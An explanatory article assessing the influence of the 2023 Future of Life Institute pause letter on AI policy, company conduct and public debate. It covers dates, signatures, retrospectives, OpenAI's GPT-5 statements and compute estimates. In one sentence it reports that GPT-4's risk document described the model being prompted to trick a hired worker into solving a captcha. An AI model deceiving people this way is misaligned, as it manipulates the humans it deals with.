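# What the 2023 AI Pause Letter Changed: Assessments of Its Influence on Policy and Public Debate

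## The letter and how its influence can be judged

"Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter", usually known as the pause letter, called on all artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the long computation that builds a model from data, and GPT-4 was then the newest model from OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, issued the letter in March 2023. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk.

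No laboratory paused, but the organisers and many observers credit the pause letter with making fear of AI respectable and with helping to bring about hearings, laws and an international summit. Others hold that it achieved nothing or did harm. These are all claims about causes, and checking them requires knowing exactly what the letter demanded and when events happened, as well as some agreement beforehand on what would count as influence.

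### What FLI asked for

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-governmental groups, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign.

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) mainly called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders and strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, preferably on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. In the FAQ, FLI added that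 it did not object to the use of products already on the market and that its call applied to very few developers.

The letter contains no method for verifying a pause and does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI wrote in its FAQ that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. It gave no figure for the threshold, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular company complied.

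FLI also wanted developers to work with policymakers on new governance systems for AI. These should include, at a minimum:

1. new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
2. oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and of large pools of computing power;
3. provenance and watermarking systems, which help people to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
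4. a robust system of auditing and certification;
5. liability for harm that AI causes;
6. robust public funding for technical research on AI safety;
7. well-resourced institutions for coping with the economic and political disruption that AI will cause, especially to democracy.

FLI counted six measures in the FAQ, probably because it combined watermarking and auditing, which Akhil (2023) puts under one bullet in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*. The content is the same. On 12 April FLI published a separate paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*.

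Little on the list was unique to the pause letter. According to its FAQ, FLI had already backed the European Union's AI Act and its proposed directive on AI liability. Even the pause had a partial precedent in a statement by OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of the computing power they used. FLI quoted this statement and replied that the time had come.

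### Dates and signature counts

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The pause letter is dated 22 March, but most people could not have read it until about a week later. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), an online forum post containing the text, is time-stamped 04:04 on 29 March, which was still the evening of 28 March in California if the forum used universal time. Fortune (2023) published a story on the morning of the 29th, and DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) gave Wednesday the 29th as the publication date.

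The text had circulated before then. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures and obtained their signatures weeks before publication. FLI also admitted in its FAQ that someone had shared the text on social media before the embargo ended. Still, wide coverage started on 28 or 29 March, so it is misleading to treat the 22nd as the day the letter became public, as Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* does.

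Starting the "after" period on 22 March, six days before coverage of the pause letter began, can distort a before-and-after comparison because hardly anyone had seen the letter during those days. If nothing changed in that time, the letter's effect will look smaller than it was. If something did change, perhaps because people were still reacting to GPT-4, released on 14 March, the researcher will wrongly attribute that change to the letter. Daily figures help a good deal, since a rise that begins on the 24th cannot come from coverage that began on the 28th.

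Even a before-and-after comparison that uses the right date cannot separate the letter's effect from that of other news that week. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) studied how the pause letter affected talk about ChatGPT by tracking "risk", "danger" and "harm", which it judged to be the letter's most salient words. But Fortune (2023) reported on 30 March that fake images of Donald Trump under arrest and of the Pope in a puffer jacket were also going viral, and people worried by those pictures would have used much the same words.

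Signature counts vary even more than dates. On 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800, while Akhil wrote in FLI's newsletter of the same day that over 30,000 people had signed. A vetting backlog probably explains most of the difference. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* quotes a notice from the letter's page in which FLI said it was still collecting signatures but had stopped displaying new ones until its vetting caught up. FLI had reason to vet signatures because the names of Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive), Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule had appeared on the list without their consent.

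A PDF that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made on 5 May shows 27,565 signatures, fewer than the newsletter had claimed five weeks before. FLI's live page showed 31,810 in August 2026. Struckman and Kupiec report over 50,000 within two months but give no source. They may have used a count of raw submissions, before FLI removed duplicates and fakes, but that is a guess, and "over 30,000" is the safer figure. The total matters less than it seems to, since Struckman and Kupiec attribute the letter's fame to the credibility of its expert signatories.

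### Four meanings of "influence"

People who disagree about what the pause letter achieved are often talking about different effects. One is **companies' conduct**, meaning whether a developer delayed, shrank or cancelled a training run, or took more care over a release. This is the only effect the letter's headline demand directly addressed.

Another kind of influence is on what people can say in public. The **Overton window**, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of policies and opinions that a politician or expert can voice at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. Overton argued that a policy's chances depend mainly on whether it lies inside that range, and much less on politicians' private preferences. A public letter could widen the window because each signatory is less exposed when others sign too. It could also widen the window even if its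 own demand is not met, if a call to stop training altogether makes a call for mandatory audits sound moderate.

**Agenda-setting** is influence on which subjects people and governments attend to, rather than on what they conclude about them. The idea comes from research on the news media. A 1972 paper by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested whether the press shapes which issues the public thinks important. A senator might hold a hearing on AI because of the pause letter and come away convinced that no new law is needed. That would be agenda-setting, but it would not change what governments **enact**. Influence on what governments enact is the remaining sense, and the seven measures above can serve as a checklist for it.

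There is some record of which of these the signatories cared about. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. They wanted to give developers an excuse for caution, get regulators moving and make the public pay attention. The sample is small and self-selected, and the students asked their questions after the coverage had broken, when signatories had some reason to play down a demand that was failing. But low expectations were common from the start. On 30 March Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* reported that few in the technology world expected either a voluntary or a government slowdown any time soon. So the absence of a pause largely answers the question about companies' training runs, but is little evidence about the letter's other possible effects.

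### Four questions for every case

Suppose a car injures a child outside a school in May. In June some parents write to the local newspaper to ask for a lower speed limit on the street, and in July the council paints a zebra crossing. The accident prompted the letter, and it could also have prompted the crossing, even if no councillor read the letter. The parents may well believe that their letter led to the crossing, but they can't tell from the timing alone.

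To find out more, one would look for the parents' letter in the council's minutes, check when the council ordered the work, ask what else was pressing on it, and notice that a crossing is a different thing from a speed limit. The same checks apply to the pause letter:

- Is there a documentary trace, meaning a text or recorded remark in which a decision-maker refers to the pause letter as a reason or occasion for acting?
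- Does the timing fit?
- Which rival causes, that is, other events that could explain the same outcome, were at work?
- Does the outcome resemble what FLI asked for?

A documentary trace is usually the best evidence of influence, but traces differ in strength. Jones (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, counts as impact both a group of European lawmakers who acted "spurred on" by the pause letter and a US Senate hearing at which members and witnesses discussed it. The hearing is much weaker evidence, because people can discuss a letter without acting on it. A politician can also cite a famous letter to support something he already planned to do. Officials rarely write down everything that influenced them, so a missing trace weakens a claim of influence but doesn't disprove it.

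Timing is mainly useful for ruling out claims of influence. Governments take months to draft most policy documents, so the pause letter could have added at most a late paragraph to one that appeared the same week. Influence is also hard to establish after a long delay, because every month brings more events that might have been the cause instead.

A policy that resembles one of the letter's demands is better evidence of the letter's influence if the demand was unusual. Many people wanted audits and liability rules in 2023, so a law containing them is poor evidence for the influence of any one campaign. A halt to large training runs, or government tracking of large pools of computing power, would be stronger evidence, though OpenAI's remark shows that the idea of limiting computing power was already in circulation.

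All four questions bear on the **counterfactual**, which is what would have happened if FLI had not published the pause letter. Nobody can observe this, so even good answers to all four would not prove that the letter had an influence. It is also quite possible that some hearing or statement would have come anyway and that the letter brought it forward by a few weeks. That would count as influence, but less than if the hearing or statement would not have happened without the letter.

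### Rival causes in spring 2023

The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 corresponds to the accident in the invented town. FLI wrote the letter in reaction to these models (in it, FLI complains of a race in "recent months" and cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4), and nearly everyone else was reacting to them too. With GPT-4, OpenAI published a document on the model's risks, which described how the model could be prompted into tricking a hired worker into solving a captcha, a test meant to keep machines out. That could have alarmed legislators without FLI's letter.

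The AI race was also visible without the letter. When Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine built on ChatGPT's technology, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today". A manager at Google declared a "Code Red" and set up faster reviews for new AI products. Struckman and Kupiec cite both as background to the signatories' worries. The fake images of Trump and the Pope then showed a mass audience what the technology could do.

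Company leaders had also been issuing warnings. In February, as Axios noted, Altman wrote that OpenAI would operate as if the risks of artificial general intelligence (a system as capable as people in every area) were existential. He had also told a venture capital event that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us", a remark that Fortune already called infamous in March. This matters most for claims about the Overton window, since the head of the leading company had publicly warned of catastrophe before FLI published the letter.

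In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, called on governments to adopt its global framework for AI ethics. Neither action was fully independent of the pause letter. The Center's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited UNESCO's appeal twice in one FAQ, first as a sign of momentum "far beyond FLI's efforts" and later as an example of UNESCO using the pause letter. Both descriptions may be true, but the first suggests that UNESCO would have made its appeal without the letter, while the second suggests that the letter contributed to it.

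Finally, governments had their own AI work under way. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" the previous autumn. The British government's white paper on AI came out in late March, too soon to be a response to the letter. In Brussels, technology companies were already lobbying to keep general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks) out of the AI Act, according to a report that Akhil recommended to FLI's readers. In April the US Department of Commerce asked for public comment on AI safety and transparency, the European Data Protection Board set up a task force on GPT, and China's internet regulator issued draft rules for generative AI. Jones lists these three under general policy news and does not credit FLI with them. The Chinese draft is especially hard to connect to an American open letter published only a few weeks earlier.

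These causes are more plausible alternatives to the pause letter for some changes than for others. The fake images could explain a new interest in watermarking, but hardly a sudden willingness to talk about human extinction. Altman's remarks are a stronger alternative explanation for that willingness. ChatGPT's popularity could account for almost any rise in attention to AI, so a claim that the pause letter put AI on a government's agenda needs more evidence than timing.

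## What the organisers and signatories say it achieved

Organisers and signatories of the pause letter assessed it publicly in September 2023, when the six months they had proposed were over, and a few have done so again since. They agree that the pause did not happen, but disagree about how much credit the letter deserves for the attention governments were giving AI by then. Some also describe the letter's purpose differently from how FLI did in March.

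### FLI's six-month retrospective

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) came out on 21 September, a day before the anniversary. FLI wrote there that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", and then listed four things that had happened "since then":

- the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law;
- the US Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks from AI;
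- emergency meetings had taken place at the White House;
- polls had shown widespread public concern about AI's catastrophic potential, and a preference among Americans for slowing down.

"Since then" gives only the order of events. FLI did not argue that the letter had caused any of the four developments, or name any official who had acted because of it. But someone who has just read that the letter started a global conversation will probably take all four as results of the letter.

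The Future of Life Institute's press release of the same text links to evidence only for its claim about polls, citing news stories of 9 August and 19 September. Polls reported that late can show that people were worried in the summer of 2023, but they can show that worry had grown since March only if the pollsters had asked the same question before the letter came out.

The claim about the global conversation is wrong if taken literally. Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken publicly of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future, before the letter appeared. *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* (Hurst, 2023) recalls that the letter arrived amid a flurry of public interest in generative AI. But being interested in chatbots is different from being worried about them, so a weaker claim could still be true. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)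 has made narrower claims. Its newsletter from the same month, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, describes the conversation as one about existential risks. By March 2024, FLI was crediting the letter with a debate on whether to halt giant AI experiments temporarily. This version is the easiest to believe, because the letter itself proposed the halt.

In the retrospective, FLI asked governments to register large accumulations of computing resources and set up rigorous audits of powerful systems, rather than asking for another six-month pause. It also wanted developers to need a licence before deploying such a system, which they would get only by proving that it was safe, secure and ethical. Registration and audits were close to measures in the original letter, but licensing went further than the certification FLI had asked for there. These proposals were not entirely new in September,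 since the press release links to *Policymaking in the Pause*, FLI's paper from April.

The bigger change was that FLI now addressed its policy demands to governments, though it also had a list of questions for the companies. In March it had called on the laboratories first, and on governments only if the laboratories failed to act quickly. FLI still had a halt on its agenda but set no date for it. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, said that political leaders needed the legal and technical means to steer AI development and to halt it when it became dangerous.

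### The verdicts of eight signatories

FLI published statements from eight prominent signatories with the retrospective. Stuart Russell's was the most favourable to the letter. He had once imagined an email exchange in which an alien civilisation warns humanity that it is about to arrive, and humanity sends back an out-of-office reply. After the pause letter, he wrote, humanity and its governments "returned to the office" and read the message. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, wrote that he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known, and that the public's response had been "mindblowing".

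The others gave the letter little credit in their anniversary statements. Yoshua Bengio, the political scientist Danielle Allen and Rachel Bronson, who ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, welcomed the attention of governments but did not attribute it to the letter. Yuval Noah Harari recalled the experts' warning but did not say whether anyone had heeded it. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, did not assess the six months.

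Two of the eight people FLI chose to quote linked the letter to a change in the world. They may well be right, but neither is independent of the project. Russell had advised on the text. Tallinn is a co-founder of FLI, as the institute mentions in its newsletter, although the retrospective introduces him only as a co-founder of Skype and the file-sharing service Kazaa.

The psychologist Gary Marcus was the bleakest of the eight. He saw a lot of talk and "lots of photo opportunities", but no new laws, no major company that had committed itself to transparency about its training data, and no method for stopping language models from making things up. (He must have had Western countries in mind, since China by then had an approval process for chatbots.)

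Marcus was more positive about the letter in his own essay, *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, than in the statement he gave FLI. He wrote that AI policy was getting vastly more attention throughout the world and that he would "definitely" give the letter some credit for that. He pointed to public hearings, bills before Congress and the high-level advisory body on AI that the United Nations was building. But he called American policy "largely notional", because voluntary guidelines are not laws and a bill may never pass.

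The two texts are compatible, because Marcus thought that the letter had helped set the agenda but that hardly anything had been enacted. He mildly regretted signing, because people had misread the letter as a ban on all AI research and had accused him of hyping AI, but he was glad that it had "opened the conversation". By 2026 he was much harsher about alarm in general, arguing in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned of imminent human-level AI had sped up the race they wanted to slow. That criticism covers a wider group than the letter's signatories.

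### Tegmark's and Aguirre's accounts

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is FLI's president and helped to lead the campaign. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said many people had been anxious about AI's progress but had kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". His key goal was to make it safe for them to discuss whether to slow down. In another interview, reposted by the newsletter AIPressRoom, he described this as moving the Overton window and called that part a success. He was less pleased that the companies were still going "full steam ahead" and that the United States had no meaningful regulation.

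As evidence of success, Tegmark cited the Senate hearings, politicians who suddenly felt comfortable asking about AI, people from outside the field who had begun to weigh in, and opinion polls. He told Albergotti that the polls had "really changed" after the letter and that a recent one showed two-thirds of Americans wanting some kind of pause, but he gave no earlier figure for comparison. In the retrospective, Bronson wrote that two-thirds of American adults wanted regulation of generative AI. Both figures may be accurate, but someone can want regulation without wanting a pause, so they are not interchangeable as evidence that FLI's idea had caught on.

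Aguirre, who organised the letter, was also hopeful that autumn. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* he described the coming British summit as the best bet for "slowing down" AI development, which the reporters called "a subtle reframing" of his six-month goal. He dismissed the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from companies, and he hoped for American legislation in 2024. He also argued that China's approval process proved that governments could slow the release of AI products if they wanted to. Axios itself judged that the organisers had lost the battle for a pause but might be winning a longer one, since the letter had helped to make deep fears about AI normal. (Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the company Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter had hurt its authors' cause.)

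In *The Pause Letter*, published on 22 March, Aguirre (2024) applauded President Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries had signed at the British summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. He did not claim that the letter had produced these policies. He wrote that it "represented" a widespread and rapidly growing concern, and if he is right, that concern could have led to both the letter and the policies.

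He harshly criticised the companies, saying they had admitted the danger and then, if anything, "sped up", investing vast sums in infrastructure to train still larger models. In his view, they had shown that they put speed and competitive advantage first, so lawmakers would have to impose safety on them. He concluded that regulation had progressed, but more slowly than the technology.

Aguirre overstated the letter's influence when he wrote in his review that company leaders had "subsequently" acknowledged the risks in interviews, joint statements and Senate hearings. Some of them did, but Altman's best-known warnings came before the letter, so they can't be a response to it.

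Aguirre also called the letter's proposed measures "more urgent than ever" and repeated most of them: audited safety protocols, regulators with real powers, liability, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with disruption. He left out watermarking and the tracking of computing power, and added cybersecurity standards. He set no new date for a pause but argued that society could get AI's benefits without building vastly more powerful systems.

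### Häggström's defence

Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, signed the letter and has since defended it against the charge that it failed. In Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, he said that an immediate pause had never been realistic and that six months would not have been enough anyway. He explained that the signatories had proposed a pause "for concreteness", to start a discussion. In his view, this had put the risks on the public agenda, and he considered it a success that he and the journalist were having the conversation.

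That last test is far too easy, because any letter famous enough for a reporter to ask about would pass it. The point about concreteness is better. A proposal to stop training above the level of GPT-4 for six months asks to be accepted or rejected in a way that a general expression of concern does not. Struckman and Kupiec, the MIT students who surveyed early signatories, also praised FLI for making a concrete proposal and thought this had brought such different experts together. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford and another signatory, was more cautious than Häggström. He told Analytics India Magazine only that the Overton window did "seem to have shifted" towards political discussion of AI's harms.

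The other charge is that the letter did damage by drawing attention away from AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as bias, deepfakes and loss of privacy. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, answered that this depends on whether the total amount of attention is fixed. Suppose that newspapers print 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 20 about extinction and 80 about present harms. If the total can't grow and the number about extinction rises to 50, the number about present harms must fall to 50. But if the alarm leads editors to print 200 articles in all, 150 of them can be about present harms, which is nearly twice as many as before. (The numbers are invented.)

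Häggström cites two preliminary studies on which of these happened. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and funding for AI ethics in 2023, which pointed to a substantial net gain over the rest of the year after GPT-4 and that spring's open letters. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read or heard about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling problems of AI ethics. Häggström, who says his heart is on the safety side, treats neither study as conclusive. He notes that "plenty of confounders", meaning other things that changed at the same time, prevent strong conclusions about causes in Grunewald's study.

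This is a good reply to people who are certain that the letter deprived AI ethics of attention, but it also counts against Häggström's own claim in the magazine that the letter put the risks of AI on the public agenda. If the release of GPT-4 makes it impossible to say how the letter affected AI ethics, it makes it equally hard to say that the letter changed the public agenda.

### Was a pause ever the aim?

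Tegmark and Häggström said that they had not expected a pause, or that it was not the main point. Neither said that FLI had not wanted one, though their remarks could easily be taken that way. What FLI published in March 2023 contradicts the claim that a pause was never the aim.

The letter's central demand was a pause, and Fortune reported it that way on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also presented a pause as achievable, writing in the text that Stein-Perlman reposted that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies and "we can do so here". Two days after the coverage began, FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) again described a pause as what the letter called for. Tegmark told the Boston Globe at the time that "we're trying to pause development", according to a summary by MIT News. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus defended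 the letter against its critics as a request for a brief pause on one very specific project.

Some evidence suggests that FLI did not expect companies to comply within weeks. It gave no method for verifying a pause and no threshold of computing power, and it would have needed both. The blogger Zvi, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, thought a pause could build good habits and lay the groundwork for future cooperation. But he meant an actual pause in training, and a discussion about pausing would not build the same habits.

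In September 2023, Tegmark called the letter a success but still told the Guardian that work on more powerful models "has to be put on pause" until they could meet agreed safety standards, as The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter* reported. He expected the standards to cause the pause, because companies would have to wait until they could meet them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes a later, stricter FLI statement, building on the pause letter, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there was scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

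FLI wanted a pause in March 2023 and continued to want one. It is uncertain whether it already cared more about the conversation than about the pause, as Tegmark said six months later.

### What the early signatories expected

The best evidence for low expectations is a study by Struckman and Kupiec, written for a university course and posted without peer review. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT, hoping that people there would be more likely to answer a message from their own university. Recipients could choose a half-hour interview or an online form.

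Many contributors signed despite reservations about the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line but valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the famous names could give the letter public impact. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe any signatory expected a six-month pause. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy with the side effects even if the moratorium failed.

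Others wanted a pause even though they thought it unlikely. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, thought a pause would be wise and suspected that companies had slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know. James Koppel, who worried mainly about human extinction, considered any system more powerful than GPT-4 too unsafe to develop.

The sample has several biases, some of which Struckman and Kupiec point out. It contains almost nobody who disagreed with the letter strongly enough to refuse to sign. It leans towards people with public email addresses and people at MIT, where Tegmark teaches. FLI had personally recruited hundreds of prominent people before publication, and the tens of thousands who added their names later may have been more hopeful.

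Non-response is an even larger problem. The students emailed 143 people, and 37 contributed. Even if all 37 had signed without any hope of a pause, the share of the 143 who had signed without hope could be anywhere from 26%, if everyone who did not reply had been hopeful, to 100%. The low end is implausible, but the bias could well run in that direction. Someone who had hoped for a pause, and could see by May that none was coming, may not have wanted to spend half an hour talking about it. The contributors also read and approved the students' account of their views, which protects against misquotation but gave them a chance to remove anything that had come to look naive.

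Even so, the students collected these answers about four months before the anniversary, so the signatories did not invent their low expectations in September to excuse a failure. But Struckman and Kupiec's finding is about the people who signed, most of whom had no part in writing the letter, so it is poor evidence of why FLI published it.

### Goals restated afterwards

Suppose the parents in the invented town didn't get a lower speed limit, and then explained that their real goal was to get people talking about road safety. They might be sincere. But they would have replaced a demand that could visibly fail with a goal they were almost certain to meet, because a car had just injured a child there.

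Tegmark's account of his key goal, "mainstreaming" a conversation, has the same weakness. That goal has no threshold or deadline, whereas observers can check, at least roughly, whether companies stopped training larger models for six months. After ChatGPT, people were also going to talk more about AI in 2023 whatever FLI did.

Tegmark may still be right about the letter's effect. He claims that people who were already worried about AI kept quiet until the letter made it safe to speak, which is more specific than saying that talk about AI increased. If he is right, there should be researchers or officials who say they held back before March 2023 and spoke up because of the letter. Their testimony would be much stronger evidence than the hearings and polls he cited, but he did not name any such people to Albergotti.

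## Whether any AI company slowed down

The pause FLI proposed would have ended on 22 September 2023, counting from the letter's date, or 28 September, counting from the first wide coverage. No leading laboratory announced a pause, but OpenAI said several times during those months that it was not training GPT-5, the expected successor to GPT-4. Those statements could look like quiet compliance.

### OpenAI's statements about GPT-5

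Altman first addressed the question on 13 April 2023, speaking by video link at an MIT event. He said an earlier version of the pause letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Gizmodo quoted him as saying, "We are not, and won't for some time," and he called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect. He also complained that the letter had left out safety issues with other things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) took him to mean plugins, which connected GPT-4 to the internet and to other software.

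Altman gave a technical reason for not building a bigger model. He said at an MIT event that month that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would make its models better in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023).

On 16 May Altman repeated the denial under oath to a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Josh Hawley had asked whether he would pause for six months or longer. Altman answered that OpenAI was "not currently training" what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). The rush transcript prints this answer under Hawley's name, but it is plainly Altman's. Those six months ran to mid-November, well past the end of FLI's proposed pause.

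Altman went on to say, "I think the frame of the letter is wrong," arguing that nobody had explained what would happen after the six-month pause. He preferred audits, safety standards that a model would have to pass before training, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and need to pause, but he had not yet seen anything worrying enough to stop it from training the next model.

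At an event in India in June, Altman said OpenAI was "nowhere close" to starting on GPT-5 because it still needed new ideas, and he mentioned safety audits as part of the remaining work. In November he said that OpenAI had difficult scientific problems to solve first and needed more computing power, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman says today's AI will be "quaint" by next year* (2023). He had already described a chip shortage in May, when he told senators that OpenAI had so few chips that it would be better if people used its products less.

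OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model" when it set up a new safety committee. The announcement came on 28 May 2024, fourteen months after the pause letter (Axios, *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model*, 2024).

Some evidence counts against this chronology. The Decoder noted that Morgan Stanley, a bank, had concluded in February 2023 from sales of graphics chips that GPT-5 training was already under way. In December 2024 TechSpot summarised a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-5 had been in development for 18 months, which puts the start around June 2023. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had begun a training run in mid-2023 partly to test a design for the new model. Altman's testimony could still be literally true, since a test run is not the full run, but "not training GPT-5" left room for a good deal of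 preparation.

### Why this was not compliance

To comply with the pause letter, a company would have had to drop or delay something it otherwise meant to do. Altman said that OpenAI, for reasons unrelated to FLI, had no plans for a training run of the kind the letter asked companies to pause. He never said that it had dropped or delayed anything to comply.

The timing also suggests that OpenAI decided to hold off on GPT-5 before the letter, rather than in response to it. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, so training must have finished by about mid-September 2022. If his denials are accurate, OpenAI had therefore gone at least six months without starting on GPT-5 when the letter came out. The letter could still have made OpenAI hold off for longer than it otherwise would have.

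OpenAI did cancel one project during the period. Its engineers had begun work on a model called Arrakis in late 2022, and by the middle of 2023 OpenAI had scrapped the launch, according to Victor and Holmes (2023), in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback*. This might look like the kind of change in conduct that FLI wanted. But the purpose of Arrakis was to run ChatGPT more cheaply, and Fortune (2023) gave its failure to meet expectations as the reason for dropping it. Some executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, were reportedly disappointed. (The Journal later used the name Arrakis for the mid-2023 test of GPT-5's design, so the accounts do not agree on what the project was.)

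Altman's statements did not amount to the verifiable, industry-wide pause that FLI wanted, because outsiders could not check them and they did not bind other companies.

### What the other laboratories were training

Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023 and was already developing Gemini, a larger system designed from the start to handle images as well as text. The Decoder reasoned that Gemini should give Google the most powerful AI system later that year, because GPT-5 was still far off. Google announced Gemini on 6 December.

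Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, released Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024. It trained Claude 3 partly on web pages from as late as August 2023, so at least some of the training took place after the summer had begun, but the date of the data does not show when the main run started.

Meta released Llama 2 in July. Inflection AI, a start-up, launched its chatbot Pi in May and announced on 22 November that it had finished training Inflection-2. Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, started a rival company, xAI, in July.

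None of these dates shows whether a company broke the proposed pause, because FLI asked for a halt in training, and months can pass between training and release. The pause also covered only models more powerful than GPT-4.

### The arithmetic

The usual measure of a training run's size is **training compute**, the total number of arithmetic operations performed. Companies mostly keep it secret, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates it from what they disclose. Its estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, based on the likely hardware and length of the run. Epoch AI's database, *Compute-intensive models*, gives a 90% interval of 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵, so even the GPT-4 threshold is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

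The table compares models announced during the proposed pause or in the months after it.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Estimated compute (10²⁵ operations) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | Google | May 2023 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Inflection-1 | Inflection | June 2023 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 2.2 | 1.05 |
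| Inflection-2 | Inflection | November 2023 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Most of the figures come from Epoch AI. The Inflection-1 figure is based on Inflection's statement that the model used about 4% of GPT-4's compute. The Llama 2 figure is a rough calculation. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), which it described as seven times as much data as it used for Llama 2, so Llama 2 was trained on about 2.1 trillion. A common rule is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters, so training it took roughly 6 × 70 billion × 2.1 trillion operations, which is about 9 × 10²³, or 0.09 × 10²⁵.

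Claude 2 is missing from the table because it is not on Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It was therefore probably trained with less computation than GPT-4, although the list may be incomplete.

As far as anyone can tell, the models released during the six months were all below the letter's threshold, so Meta and Inflection could have honoured the pause without changing those releases. Gemini Ultra is the only model in the table clearly above the threshold, and whether Google kept to the pause depends on when it trained that model.

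The database lists 57,000 of Google's TPU v4 chips for the run. Each can perform at most 275 trillion operations a second, and a large run typically achieves about 40% of the maximum. That gives

57,000 × 2.75 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

Dividing 5.0 × 10²⁵ by this rate gives about 8 million seconds, or 92 days. Google published Gemini Ultra's test results on 6 December, so a 92-day run must have started by 5 September, more than two weeks before the proposed pause would have ended. If Google needed a month to test the model before announcing it, the run started in early August at the latest.

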